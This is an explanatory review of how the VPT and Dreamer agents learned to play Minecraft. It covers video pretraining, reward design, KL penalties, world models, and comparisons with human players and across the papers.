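The researchers tested whether all 70,000 hours were necessary by training models on different amounts of data, starting at one hour. Models trained on up to 1,000 hours used contractor recordings with true key presses, and those trained on 5,000 hours or more used pseudo-labelled web video. Before fine-tuning, only models with more than 5,000 hours made any crafting tables. After fine-tuning on the house-building recordings, only the model trained on the full dataset made stone tools.

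This is further evidence that contractor data is better used for labelling than for direct cloning. It is less clear that the extra video explains the model's ability to make stone tools. The model trained on the full dataset had 500 million weights, while all the others in the comparison had 71 million, so the new skill could come from either the extra data or the larger model.

### Lower loss, worse play

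Baker and colleagues found that policies that predicted human actions better often did not play better. They therefore could not judge a model by its loss alone, which slowed their progress.

As the foundation model trained, its loss kept falling on held-out web videos, but its loss on contractor recordings, which it never trained on, began to rise after seven epochs. Its play stopped improving about a third of the way through training but didn't get noticeably worse. After fine-tuning on the house-building recordings, later versions of the model still did better than earlier ones, so training was evidently adding something useful that didn't show in the model's play before fine-tuning.

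To compare model sizes, the researchers trained versions with 71 million, 248 million and 500 million weights. The largest had the lowest loss on web video, but the smallest had the lowest loss on contractor recordings and played best, even making a few wooden tools. After fine-tuning on the house-building recordings, the order reversed, and the largest model had the lowest loss and played best.

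Baker and colleagues suggest that the larger models had adapted too closely to the look of web video. The test games ran on the same game engine as the contractors' recorder, and its picture may differ from typical online footage. A large model would then start at a disadvantage, but it would quickly adjust to the new picture during fine-tuning and then benefit from its better general knowledge of Minecraft.

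As further evidence for this, Baker and colleagues measured loss on the contractor recordings used for the inverse dynamics model, which don't overlap with the house-building set. After only a few steps of fine-tuning on house building, every model improved on these recordings, and the largest now had the lowest loss. Adjusting to the picture would produce this result, but so could adjusting to the way contractors play, which may differ from the way people play in videos. The largest model had also trained for 30 epochs and the others for 15, and each result comes from a single training run. Baker and colleagues call the evidence "not conclusive".

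A more direct test would keep the play the same and change only the picture. Yue and colleagues did this with their own policies by compressing recordings, and found that the policies' predictions differed substantially between the compressed and uncompressed versions. The training data had been compressed but the live game had not, so the policies did well in training and played poorly. Using different resizing programs for training and play added to the problem, even when the results looked identical to a person. Using the same program for training and play and randomly varying the training images reduced the gap.

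So differences in the picture that a person would barely notice can harm a cloned policy, which makes the explanation for VPT more plausible. But Yue and colleagues did not show that these differences harm larger models more. Once they had reduced the differences, their larger models generally played better without fine-tuning. People who compared videos of the models playing preferred the larger models, and the largest finished a driving course in 36.8 seconds on average, against 41.1 for the smallest. In a simple shooting game, the difference between the models was too small to mean much.

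Other studies suggest that the match between training and test conditions matters. In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023), lower loss generally meant higher scores on Atari games and the dungeon game NetHack. The agents in that study copied expert policies instead of people in assorted web videos, and the games gave frequent rewards. *Offline Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Scales to Large Models* (2024) reports a case more like VPT's, in which the model with the lower loss did significantly worse at a simulated stacking task. However, the two models had different training objectives, so their losses were hardly comparable.

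The loss is also unreliable because it counts every frame equally, and most frames show a player walking or digging. A policy can predict these well and still miss the few clicks that complete a crafting table. Yue and colleagues saw a similar problem in the shooting game Quake, in a maze where the player must press three buttons to open a door. Without an instruction to press them, their policies often missed at least one. The researchers point out that skipping a button differs only slightly from what the recorded players did.

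### Playing for minutes with six seconds of memory

A VPT agent fine-tuned with reinforcement learning can make a diamond pickaxe in three to ten minutes when it succeeds. Its memory covers only 6.4 seconds, so by the time it mines iron, it no longer has the frames in which it chopped its first tree. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) examined how the agent keeps track of the task. They studied a fine-tuned version with about 250 million weights, so their results may not hold for the foundation model, which was trained only by imitation.

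The agent can track its progress partly from the items in its hotbar. If it sees a stone pickaxe there but no iron one, it can tell that it needs iron. When Jucys and colleagues started the agent with enough logs for a crafting table, it crafted with them in most of several hundred games, even though it had no memory of chopping a tree. But the hotbar can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also copes when its items are in a part of the inventory that is visible only with the menu open.

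The researchers therefore looked at which past frames the agent uses. The network has four attention layers with 16 heads each, and every head spreads its attention over the 128 frames in memory. At each moment, the researchers took the highest weight that any of the 64 heads gave to each frame. The last three or four frames always had high weights. So did a few older "key frames" that some heads kept attending to as the game went on, such as the moment a block of dirt or stone broke and the message that appears when the player first makes a stone pickaxe.

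Jucys and colleagues suggest that the recent frames show the agent what it is currently doing, while the key frames show which stage of the task it has reached. They call this speculative, and attention weights alone can't show whether it is true. One head attended to every fourth frame even when the researchers showed the agent the same picture a thousand times, so attention to a frame doesn't always depend on what the frame shows.

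Removing the memory gives stronger evidence that the agent needs it. When the researchers reset the memory at every step, the agent barely managed to reach a tree and chop one log, and it couldn't craft anything. But this test removes the recent frames along with the key frames. An agent that can't tell what it did a twentieth of a second ago would struggle to drag planks across a menu, even if it knew which stage of the task it had reached. A test of the key frames would have to remove only those and check whether the agent loses track of the stage.

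In a less drastic test, the researchers replaced 128 consecutive frames with plain red, which effectively wiped the agent's memory, and then let the normal picture return. The agent was facing a tree, and within a few frames it was again almost certain to attack, but its choice of where to look took much longer to recover. In a smaller intervention, Jucys and colleagues took a recorded episode from their experiment with a villager under tree leaves and switched off each of the network's 8,192 attention outputs in turn. This changed the probability of attacking only when the agent was already uncertain whether to attack.

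Some information lasts longer than 128 frames. When the researchers inserted a single picture of the inventory early in a game, the agent's action probabilities still differed by about 0.1% after that picture had left the memory. The attention layers can pass traces of earlier frames into the stored values for later ones. The effect is so small, though, that it probably does little to keep the agent on task for several minutes.

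## Reinforcement learning towards a diamond pickaxe

With imitation alone, the foundation model made only about one crafting table every five hours. To improve on this, Baker and colleagues let it play for itself and used reinforcement learning to train it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting in a new world. They used a version with 248 million weights because the largest one would have needed too much computing power.

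The best agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of its games. In its announcement, OpenAI attributed this success to starting with an agent that had learned to copy people. Most reinforcement learning agents explore by acting randomly, and OpenAI argued that copying people is probably a much better way to find something useful. The experiments support this, but the agent also needed rewards for many intermediate items and a penalty that kept it close to what it had learned from the videos.

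### Points for every item on the way

The researchers built the reward function by working backwards through the technology tree. They began with the diamond pickaxe, added the three diamonds and two sticks needed to craft it, then the iron pickaxe needed to mine diamonds, and so on down to logs. The quantities are rough estimates of what a human player would gather. For example, the 11 cobblestones, which players get by mining stone, are enough for a stone pickaxe (three) and a furnace (eight).

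They then added some useful but nonessential items. Coal can fuel the furnace and make torches, which light up caves and keep enemies from appearing. Five logs are enough to craft everything on the list, but the agent gets points for up to eight because spare wood can serve as fuel or replace a lost crafting table.

| Item | Number rewarded | Points each | Points in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
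| Planks | 20 | 1/20 | 1 |
| Stick | 16 | 1/16 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 1/11 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | 5 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Torch | 16 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron ingot | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Diamond | no limit | 8/3 | 8 for three |
| Diamond pickaxe | no limit | 8 | 8 for one |

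Each item belongs to one of four tiers, with a base reward of 1 for wood and stone, 2 for items that need coal, 4 for iron and 8 for diamond. The researchers divided each item's base reward by the quantity of that item they expected the agent to collect. Otherwise 20 planks would earn 20 times as much as a crafting table, and the agent might concentrate on planks.

An agent that collects all the wood and stone items therefore has 8 points. Coal and torches bring it to 12, and the iron items to 24. Three diamonds and a diamond pickaxe add 16, for a total of 40. The agent can score more than 40 because the researchers set no limit on diamonds or diamond pickaxes, as they wanted it to keep mining after its first pickaxe.

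These rewards rise much less steeply than those in the MineRL contests, where a diamond was worth 1,024 times as much as a log. Here an agent can earn 60% of the 40 points without finding a diamond.

Some of the guesses about what would be useful were wrong for this agent. After training, it rarely collected the spare logs, placed its torches or burned coal in the furnace. Baker and colleagues based the reward on what a person would find useful and did not adjust it to the agent's behaviour.

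### Long gaps between rewards

Even with 15 rewarded items, the reward is sparse. Human players often need more than 10,000 actions, or over eight minutes, to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. The training method gives almost no weight to rewards that far away, because it does not maximise the plain sum of the points. It maximises a discounted sum,

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …, with γ = 0.999,

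where r_t is the number of points the agent receives at step t. Every further step of delay takes 0.1% off the weight of a reward, which adds up quickly at 20 steps a second.

| Delay before the reward | Weight |
|---|---|
| 60 actions (hitting a tree until it yields a log) | 0.94 |
| 970 actions (a proficient player's first crafting table) | 0.38 |
| 2,790 actions (stone tools) | 0.06 |
| 10,000 actions (a diamond, after the iron pickaxe) | 0.00005 |

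A log three seconds away counts about a thousand times as much as a diamond 10,000 actions away, even though the diamond is worth 21 times as many points.

So much happens in eight minutes of play that it is hard to tell whether one particular action helped to find the diamond. Discounting keeps this noise out of the training by giving distant rewards little weight. As a result, however, an agent with a new iron pickaxe gets practically no guidance from the diamond reward until it is within a minute or two of finding a diamond, so its behaviour before then has to come from something other than that reward.

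### A deceptive reward

Rewarding intermediate items can also teach the agent to do something that makes the next item harder to get. Baker and colleagues give the example of an agent that has just made a wooden pickaxe and is still next to its crafting table. The next reward is for cobblestone, and the quickest way to get some is to dig straight down, but this leaves behind the table that the agent needs to make a stone pickaxe. It would do better to spend a few seconds breaking the table first, which puts it back in the inventory.

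If picking up the table takes three seconds, or 60 actions, the detour loses the agent at most 0.06 points, because all 11 cobblestones together are worth 1 point and a delay of 60 actions lowers that by about 6%. The stone pickaxe is worth 1 point, or 0.37 points if the agent makes it 1,000 actions later. An agent that could already make stone pickaxes would clearly gain by taking the table, even with discounting.

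The difficulty comes from the order in which the agent learns. Early in training, it earns rewards for cobblestone much more often than for a stone pickaxe, so the detour almost always only delays the reward. Training then strengthens the habit of digging at once, which makes the agent even less likely to have cobblestone and a table at the same time and learn the value of having both.

The stone pickaxe, furnace, iron pickaxe and diamond pickaxe all require a crafting table, and together they account for 14 of the 40 points. The agent can build another table if it has enough wood, which is one reason for rewarding the spare logs. Baker and colleagues did not measure how much this problem slowed training, but the best agent learned to return to tables it had placed earlier.

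### Learning from the agent's own games

The training method, phasic policy gradient, makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse.

The expectation comes from a value function, an extra output of the same network that estimates the discounted reward still to come. It lets the agent get credit for progress before any points arrive. For example, if the estimate rises as a log begins to crack, the agent gets credit for attacking before it has the log. This matters because the method gives direct credit for a reward mostly to the few dozen actions just before it. With Baker and colleagues' settings, the first of the 60 attack presses gets only about 5% of the log's reward directly. The rest of its credit depends on the value function having learned to expect more reward when a log is half broken.

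Imitation doesn't require a value function, so the researchers had to add one at the start of reinforcement learning. If the new output had random weights, its predictions of future reward would be random, and the first updates would strengthen or weaken actions arbitrarily. The researchers set the weights to zero instead, which seemed to prevent these harmful updates.

Training alternates between two phases. The "wake" phase updates the policy and the value function, using each piece of recorded play at most once and limiting how much the policy can change. The "sleep" phase reuses recorded play up to six times to improve the value estimates, while a penalty keeps the policy close to what it was. This split is based on the assumption that repeated training on the same games harms a policy more than a value function, because the policy may adapt to chance events in those games. Reusing the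 recorded play gets more training out of each game, which is useful when the game is slow to run.

### Keeping what the agent learned from video

Reinforcement learning can destroy a skill before the agent ever uses it, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The foundation model never smelted iron in its own games, but it had trained on videos of players smelting, so it might be able to do it if it had a furnace, ore and fuel. During reinforcement learning, the agent first spends a long time getting better at chopping trees and making planks. Each update changes weights that its other skills also rely on, so by the time it builds a furnace, it may have lost the ability to smelt.

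To counter it, Baker and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning and added a KL penalty (named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler) to the loss:

L = ρ · KL(π_pt, π_θ)

KL(π_pt, π_θ) = Σ π_pt(a | o) · log [π_pt(a | o) / π_θ(a | o)], summed over all actions a.

Here π_pt is the frozen policy, π_θ is the policy being trained, and o is the frames so far. The number ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when both policies give every action the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge.

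The KL term penalises a new policy especially heavily for giving up something players occasionally do, and a skill such as smelting depends on these occasional actions. Suppose the frozen policy right-clicks 2% of the time in some situation. If the new policy right-clicks 4% of the time, the KL term is 0.006. If the new policy right-clicks only 0.01% of the time, the term is 0.086, about 14 times as large. The term becomes infinite if the probability falls to zero.

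The protection is probably indirect, though. If the researchers computed the penalty on frames from the agent's own games, as is usual, it could not measure how the two policies differed at a furnace until the agent reached one. Until then, the penalty could preserve the agent's ability to smelt only by limiting how much the network changed overall.

The KL penalty replaces the entropy bonus, which many reinforcement learning methods use to keep the agent trying new things. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and it is highest when all actions are equally likely. An entropy bonus therefore pushes the agent towards random key presses whenever it has no reason to prefer one action to another. (Apart from a constant, it amounts to a KL penalty with a completely random policy in place of the frozen one and the two policies swapped in the formula.)

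Random key presses are a poor default in Minecraft, though they are reasonable in a game with few controls and frequent rewards. With the KL penalty, the agent defaults to what players in the videos tend to do, such as walking on, opening the inventory or exploring a cave, so it still acts sensibly during the long stretch between the iron pickaxe and the first diamond.

The strength of the penalty was a compromise. When ρ was high, the agent could not properly learn to earn the reward, and when it was low, the agent forgot its skills. The researchers started at 0.2 and multiplied ρ by 0.9995 after every iteration, which is one round of play and training. After about 4,000 iterations, that leaves

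0.2 × 0.9995^4000 ≈ 0.027.

The penalty halves about every 1,400 iterations, or roughly every two days of the six-day run. Baker and colleagues write that this schedule guarantees the policy can eventually maximise the reward, however different it has to become from the frozen policy. That may be true of a much longer run, but the penalty still had about 14% of its original strength when theirs ended.

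The researchers also trained an agent without the penalty. It stopped improving after about 100,000 episodes and never got beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, the four items it could already obtain before reinforcement learning. They conclude that while it practised these, it lost the skills needed to make a wooden pickaxe.

This fits the evidence, but the agents differed in other ways too. Without the penalty, the usual learning rate (the size of each update) damaged the agent so much that it didn't even learn to collect logs. The researchers tried five rates and kept the best, about a seventh of the usual one. They suspect the penalty also prevents overly large updates early on, while the value function is still unreliable. The agent apparently had no entropy bonus either, so nothing in its training encouraged it to explore.

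The comparison is good evidence that the penalty was necessary in this set-up, but weaker evidence that forgetting was the reason. A more direct test, which Baker and colleagues don't report, would be to give the stalled agent the materials for a wooden pickaxe and check whether it was worse at making one than the policy it started from.

### Four training runs

The main experiment compares four agents that have the same reward function but different starting points or penalties. The early-game model in the table is the foundation model trained further to imitate players' first five minutes in a new world.

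| Starting point | Added term | Mean reward | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | entropy bonus | almost none | no reliable log collection |
| Foundation model | KL penalty | about 13 | everything up to iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game model | KL penalty | about 25 | the whole sequence, including the diamond pickaxe |
| Early-game model | none | at most 4 | logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

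(The maximum of 4 in the last row follows from the reward table, since each of the four kinds of item is worth 1 point in all.)

The agent that started from random weights occasionally got sticks by breaking leaves, but otherwise it earned almost no reward. Its entropy bonus setting probably didn't cause the failure, since it had worked well in earlier Minecraft research, although that research used simpler controls.

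The agent that started from the foundation model learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, but not to smelt the ore into ingots. Without ingots, it could earn at most 16 points: 8 for wood and stone, 4 for coal and torches, and 4 for ore. It averaged about 13, but that average could come from scoring 13 in every game or from scoring 16 in half of them and 10 in the other half.

Baker and colleagues think the agent failed at smelting because the foundation model was too unlikely to smelt iron, even when it had everything it needed. Training on the videos had taken the agent much further than random play could, but it still faced the same exploration problem with smelting.

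The agent that started from the early-game model got past this point. Its mean score was 25, though hardly any game can have earned exactly one point beyond the 24 for everything up to an iron pickaxe. Up to a fifth of its games ended without an iron pickaxe and so lost at least 4 of those points each. Without diamonds, the mean could therefore have been only a little over 23, so some games must have earned points for diamonds.

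The rest of the reward must come from diamonds and diamond pickaxes, although only about one game in five had any diamonds. A rough calculation gives a mean of two or three diamonds in those games, or more if the agent often missed some of the lower-reward items. A pickaxe takes three diamonds, so many of these games may have had enough, but a few games with very many diamonds could also produce this mean.

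It is unclear why the early-game videos helped with smelting, since the extra round of imitation had taught the model no new skills. But it had made the model craft more, so the agent presumably built furnaces earlier and more often, which gave it more chances to smelt something by luck. The videos may also have raised the probability of smelting itself, since five minutes is long enough for a good player to get to a furnace.

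The researchers used the early-game model for the main experiment, although the house-building model could already make stone tools. In a preliminary experiment, the house-building model learned faster at first and was still ahead halfway through. After 800,000 episodes, however, the early-game model had overtaken it and was showing signs of smelting iron.

One possible reason is that people who have ten minutes to build a simple house don't need iron, so imitating them may have weakened the model's ability to smelt. But the order might have been different under the final settings, because the preliminary experiment used a stronger KL penalty, a higher learning rate and a reward function that gave no extra points for later items.

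### How the agent compares with people

Baker and colleagues paid contractors to attempt the same task, starting in a new world with nothing in their inventory.

| Item | Best agent | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% of games | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The agent was more reliable than the contractors up to the first diamond, but much less reliable at the last step, crafting the pickaxe. About four in five contractors who found a diamond went on to make a diamond pickaxe, while the agent did so in only about one in eight of the games where it found diamonds. In the other games, it may have run out of time, found too few diamonds, lacked sticks underground or been too far from a crafting table. It also had much less practice at this step than at any other, because it so rarely had the materials.

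It isn't entirely clear whether the agent and the human contractors were compared over the same amount of time. The agent's games lasted ten minutes, whereas the contractors had 20. The paper's text gives the human results as percentages "of episodes", which suggests the full 20 minutes. But a figure in the paper shows the share of contractors who had each item within ten minutes, and the percentages in the text may well come from that figure. If so, the comparison is fair.

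If the human results are for 20 minutes, the agent did better on iron pickaxes and diamonds in half the time, but these numbers don't show which would be ahead on diamond pickaxes after ten minutes. Scientific American reports that expert players take 20 to 30 minutes to find a diamond, which makes 15% within ten minutes look rather high. But that is a rough figure for other players, so it doesn't settle the question.

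In the main text, the researchers describe their agent as "human-level" at making iron pickaxes and mining diamonds. OpenAI's announcement extends the term to all items leading up to the diamond pickaxe. Neither text applies the term to making the diamond pickaxe itself, and the results would not support doing so.

"Human-level" also refers only to how often the agent got an item in a short game, compared with these particular players. The paper calls the contractors proficient, but the job advertisement said they needed no Minecraft experience. The agent had practised this one task over a million times. It made an iron pickaxe in a large majority of games, a clear lead over the players' 57%. The difference between almost 20% and 15% is small enough that a slightly better group of players might have reversed it.

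The winner of the open track in the 2021 MineRL contest had already found diamonds at about the same rate, but with simplified controls and five more minutes per game. Reaching that rate with mouse and keyboard controls was new, as was making a pickaxe from the diamonds.

The agent also played skilfully in ways the reward function didn't specify. It dug in efficient patterns, explored caves and used its old wooden pickaxes as furnace fuel once it moved on to iron tools. Baker and colleagues base this on watching its games, and they don't say how often it did these things or whether it learned them from the videos or from practice.

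### The cost, and a single run of each

Training ran for about six days on 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs. It covered roughly 1.4 million games of 12,000 frames each, or 16.8 billion frames. (The main text of the paper says 1.3 million games.) At normal speed, this would be nearly 27 years of continuous play, more than three times the length of the foundation model's training video.

Reinforcement learning used less than a tenth as many GPU-hours as training the largest foundation model. Most of the equipment was needed to run Minecraft. To get through so many games in six days, the researchers had to simulate the equivalent of about 1,600 at once, day and night.

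Baker and colleagues trained each agent only once because of this expense. They argue that deep learning results tend to vary little from run to run, and that their experiments with different amounts of data show consistent trends. This argument is less convincing for reinforcement learning with sparse rewards. An agent that happens to smelt its first ingot early can practise smelting for the rest of the run, while another agent with the same settings might never smelt one.

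Random variation is unlikely to explain the gap between almost no reward and 25 points. The foundation model's failure at smelting might not recur in a second run, because it depends on a rare event. The 2.5% for diamond pickaxes could also have been noticeably higher or lower.

The agent's reward function lists the technology tree item by item, so the agent didn't have to work out for itself that iron leads to diamonds. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the reward by hand and tried only one reinforcement learning algorithm. One alternative they suggest is a method that learns a model of the game. Dreamer, which works this way, later found diamonds without any human examples, although it too received a point for each of 12 steps on the way.

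## Practising inside a learned simulator of the game

The agent that made diamond pickaxes learned from about 1.3 million real games. A world model, which is a network that predicts the next frames from past frames and actions, can replace many of these games by letting an agent try actions and learn from the predicted results. The survey *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence* traces modern world models to Ha and Schmidhuber, who trained agents entirely inside a world model and then used them in the real environment.

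According to the survey *World Models* (2026), some agents use a world model to look ahead before each move, and others add play predicted by the model to their real experience. The Dreamer series of agents, developed at Google DeepMind, train their policies on predicted play. In the real game, they follow the policy without looking ahead.

### How Dreamer 3 learns

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version, which learned to find diamonds without any human examples. It has three networks: a world model, an actor (the policy) and a critic, which estimates future reward. All three train while the agent plays the real game.

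The world model compresses each picture x_t into a short code z_t. It also keeps a running memory h_t of what has happened so far:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

During real play, the model computes the code from the memory and the new picture. In predicted play there is no new picture, so the model predicts the code from the memory alone. It learns to make this prediction match the code it would have computed from the real picture. It also learns to reconstruct the picture from the code and to predict the reward and whether the game continues.

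To practise, the agent starts from a moment in its recorded games. The actor chooses an action, the world model predicts the next code and reward, and this repeats for about 15 steps, less than a second of Minecraft. The critic then estimates future reward, so the agent can learn from rewards beyond the end of the predicted sequence. The discount factor is 0.997, which gives a reward 970 actions away a weight of about 0.05, compared with 0.38 in the VPT experiments.

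A world model is useful when rewards are sparse because every frame gives it something to predict, even if the agent earns no reward. Hafner and colleagues tested how much this matters on 14 tasks by blocking different training signals from shaping the model's codes. Dreamer depended mostly on learning to reconstruct its inputs, and less on predicting rewards.

### Diamonds without human examples

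The Minecraft set-up was considerably easier than VPT's, except that it had no human examples. An earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), gives most of the details.

| | VPT agent with reinforcement learning | Dreamer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | 128 by 128 pixels | 64 by 64 pixels |
| Other inputs | none | inventory counts, item in hand, health, hunger and breath |
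| Crafting | mouse and menu | one command per item |
| Breaking blocks | normal speed | accelerated |
| Length of a game | 10 minutes | 30 minutes, or until death |
| Human examples | about 70,000 hours of video | none |
| Practice in the real game | about 14 billion steps | 100 million steps |
| Games with a diamond | almost 20% | 0.4% |

In each game, Dreamer 3 gets one point the first time it obtains each of 12 items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. It also loses 0.01 points for every heart of health it loses and gains 0.01 for every heart it recovers, so it can't gain points by hurting itself and healing. The researchers did not check whether the health reward helped.

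They also fixed a fault in the MineRL environment that ended the game as soon as the agent broke diamond ore. Sometimes the diamond fell on the ground, and the game ended before the agent could pick it up and get the point for it.

The researchers trained ten Dreamer agents, and every one found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. Even at the end of training, Dreamer found a diamond in only 0.4% of games. Hafner told Scientific American that finding at least one takes about nine days of continuous play. Each training run also took roughly nine days on a single graphics processor.

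Three reinforcement learning methods without a world model, tested under the same conditions, never found a diamond. They averaged 7.1, 6.3 and 5.1 points, compared with 9.1 for Dreamer.

### Was it impossible to learn from scratch?

Dreamer 3 shows that an agent can get through the technology tree to a diamond without human examples. In its abstract, the VPT paper describes some of its tasks as "impossible to learn from scratch via reinforcement learning", which is wrong if it means that an agent needs human examples to get that far.

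However, Baker and colleagues were writing about agents with human controls, and elsewhere in the VPT paper they use the more careful phrase "near impossible". Dreamer 3 didn't have to craft with a mouse or hold the attack button for the normal length of time. Hafner and colleagues sped up block breaking because, like Baker and colleagues, they thought a policy that picks actions at random could not feasibly learn to hold a button for hundreds of steps.

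Scores from the methods without a world model also suggest that the controls matter a great deal. With the easier controls, these methods averaged between five and seven of the 12 items, while the VPT agent that started from random weights couldn't collect logs reliably. The algorithms and inputs differed too, so the controls may not explain the whole gap. The world model added about two items to the best of these scores.

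Dreamer 3 hasn't refuted the narrower claim that the task is impossible with the human controls. The VPT paper didn't prove that claim, though, because its experiment was a single run of one algorithm.

### Dreamer 4: building the simulator

The next version, Dreamer 4, gets only the picture, at 640 by 360 pixels, and uses human controls, so it has to craft through the menus. It never plays the real game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), the researchers trained it on 2,541 hours of the contractor recordings that OpenAI released with VPT, holding out a tenth for testing. They chose to train offline partly with robots in mind, since a half-trained robot can do damage while it practises.

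In the first of three training phases, the agent learns to simulate the game. A network called a tokenizer compresses each frame into 256 tokens, each a list of 32 numbers. During training, the researchers hide up to 90% of a frame, and the tokenizer has to reconstruct all of it. A larger network, the dynamics model, then learns to predict the tokens of the next frame from earlier frames and actions.

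The dynamics model generates each frame by diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it in steps until one plausible frame is left. Predicting the average would produce a blur, because more than one next frame is usually possible. A zombie might step left or right, for example. An early version took 64 steps per frame and generated only 0.8 frames a second. The researchers trained the network to take larger steps, so that four are enough, and made other changes to speed it up. The finished model generates 21 frames a second on one graphics processor, slightly faster than Minecraft runs.

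Dreamer 4's world model is still slower than Dreamer 3's, but it is accurate enough for an agent to train on its predictions alone. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey that has since added Dreamer 4, points out the slower speed.

Each generated frame becomes an input for the next, so small errors can accumulate. To limit this, the researchers had the network predict the clean frame directly, which produced better long videos than the usual method of predicting the change from noise to picture. They also added a little noise to past frames, which made the model less sensitive to small flaws in its own output.

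### Learning what counts as success

The recordings include a list of game events, such as a player mining iron ore. In the second phase, the researchers use these events to define 20 tasks, including mining a log, placing a crafting table and using an iron pickaxe. An event that completes the current task earns a reward.

They then add two small output networks, called heads, to the world model. The policy head learns by behavioural cloning to predict the player's actions, using only stretches of play that completed a task. The reward head learns to predict when the reward arrives. Both receive an internal summary h_t of the recent play and the task, and predict the current step and the next eight:

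L = −Σ ln p(a_{t+n} | h_t) − Σ ln p(r_{t+n} | h_t), summed over n = 0, …, 8.

The agent needs a learned reward because Minecraft isn't running during predicted play, so there is no game record of what the agent has done. If the agent appears to mine a log, the reward head has to estimate the reward from the model's predictions.

### Practising on predictions

The third phase is reinforcement learning. Each practice sequence, called a rollout, starts from a moment in the recordings. The policy head picks an action, the dynamics model predicts the next frame, and the reward head scores it. A value head, which plays the same role as the critic in Dreamer 3, estimates later rewards. This phase updates only the policy and value heads.

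For each step, the researchers calculate the advantage

A_t = R_t − v_t,

where v_t is the reward the value head expected and R_t is an updated estimate based on what happened next in the rollout. A positive advantage means that things went better than expected. Most methods make larger changes for larger advantages, but Dreamer 4 uses only the sign:

L = −½ · (average of ln π(a | s) where A ≥ 0) + ½ · (average of ln π(a | s) where A < 0) + 0.3 · (average of KL(π, π_prior)).

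Here, s is the predicted situation, π is the policy, and π_prior is a frozen copy of the cloned policy. The first term makes actions that went well more likely, and the second makes actions that went badly less likely. An action that did slightly better than expected has the same influence as one that did much better. Hafner and colleagues chose this method so that tasks with large rewards would not dominate the others.

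The last term is a KL penalty, as in the VPT experiments, but with the policies in the opposite order. It is especially severe when the agent starts doing something players hardly ever did, whereas the VPT penalty was especially severe when the agent stopped doing something players occasionally did. For example, if the cloned policy presses a key 0.01% of the time and the new policy presses it 2% of the time, the KL term is about 0.086. With the percentages swapped, it is about 0.020. The researchers chose this order to keep the policy within "the space of reasonable behaviors".

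### The offline diamond challenge

Hafner and colleagues tested the agents in 1,000 real games of 60 minutes each, starting in random worlds with nothing in the inventory. They compared Dreamer 4 with several policies that learned only by imitation. The table shows the percentage of games in which each agent obtained an item.

| Item | VPT, early-game model | Cloned from scratch | Cloned from Gemma 3 | Cloned from the world model | Dreamer 4 |
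|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 65.3 | 95.7 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Stick | 52.6 | 95.0 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 93.5 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0 | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 6.9 | 83.9 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0 | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
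| Furnace | 0 | 16.2 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

(Gemma 3 is a general model trained on pictures and text. The VPT agent got its few stones and iron items by luck, for example from chests or from blocks that an exploding enemy had broken.)

Practising in the simulator made little difference to the early items, which the cloned policy already obtained in nearly every game. It raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0%, far more than chance would explain, and cut the average time to obtain one in successful games from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The diamond result is less precise because the 0.7% success rate represents only seven games.

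Comparing the cloned policies shows that learning to predict video is good preparation for learning to act. Trained to imitate the same recordings, the policy that started from the world model made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of games, compared with 0.6% for the one that started from scratch.

But the researchers also helped Dreamer 4 during the test by giving it a sequence of 25 instructions, such as to mine ten logs, make planks, and make and place a crafting table. Without task instructions, the policy cloned from the world model made an iron pickaxe in only 0.1% of games.

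Dreamer 4's instructions also include making a new crafting table for each pickaxe, so leaving the old one behind matters less than it did with the VPT reward.

### A hundred times less data?

Hafner and colleagues write that Dreamer 4 did much better than VPT's offline agent with 100 times less data. They compare their 2,541 hours with the 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI collected. But after filtering, the VPT foundation model trained on about 70,000 hours, about 28 times as much as Dreamer 4. Dreamer 4's data, which came from contractor recordings, also included the true key presses, while most of the VPT data had pseudo-labels.

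The choice of VPT agent matters even more. The researchers used the model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on early-game videos, and write that the VPT paper contains only two policies trained purely by imitation. There was a third, fine-tuned on house-building recordings, which could make stone tools and would have been a much stronger baseline for the early items.

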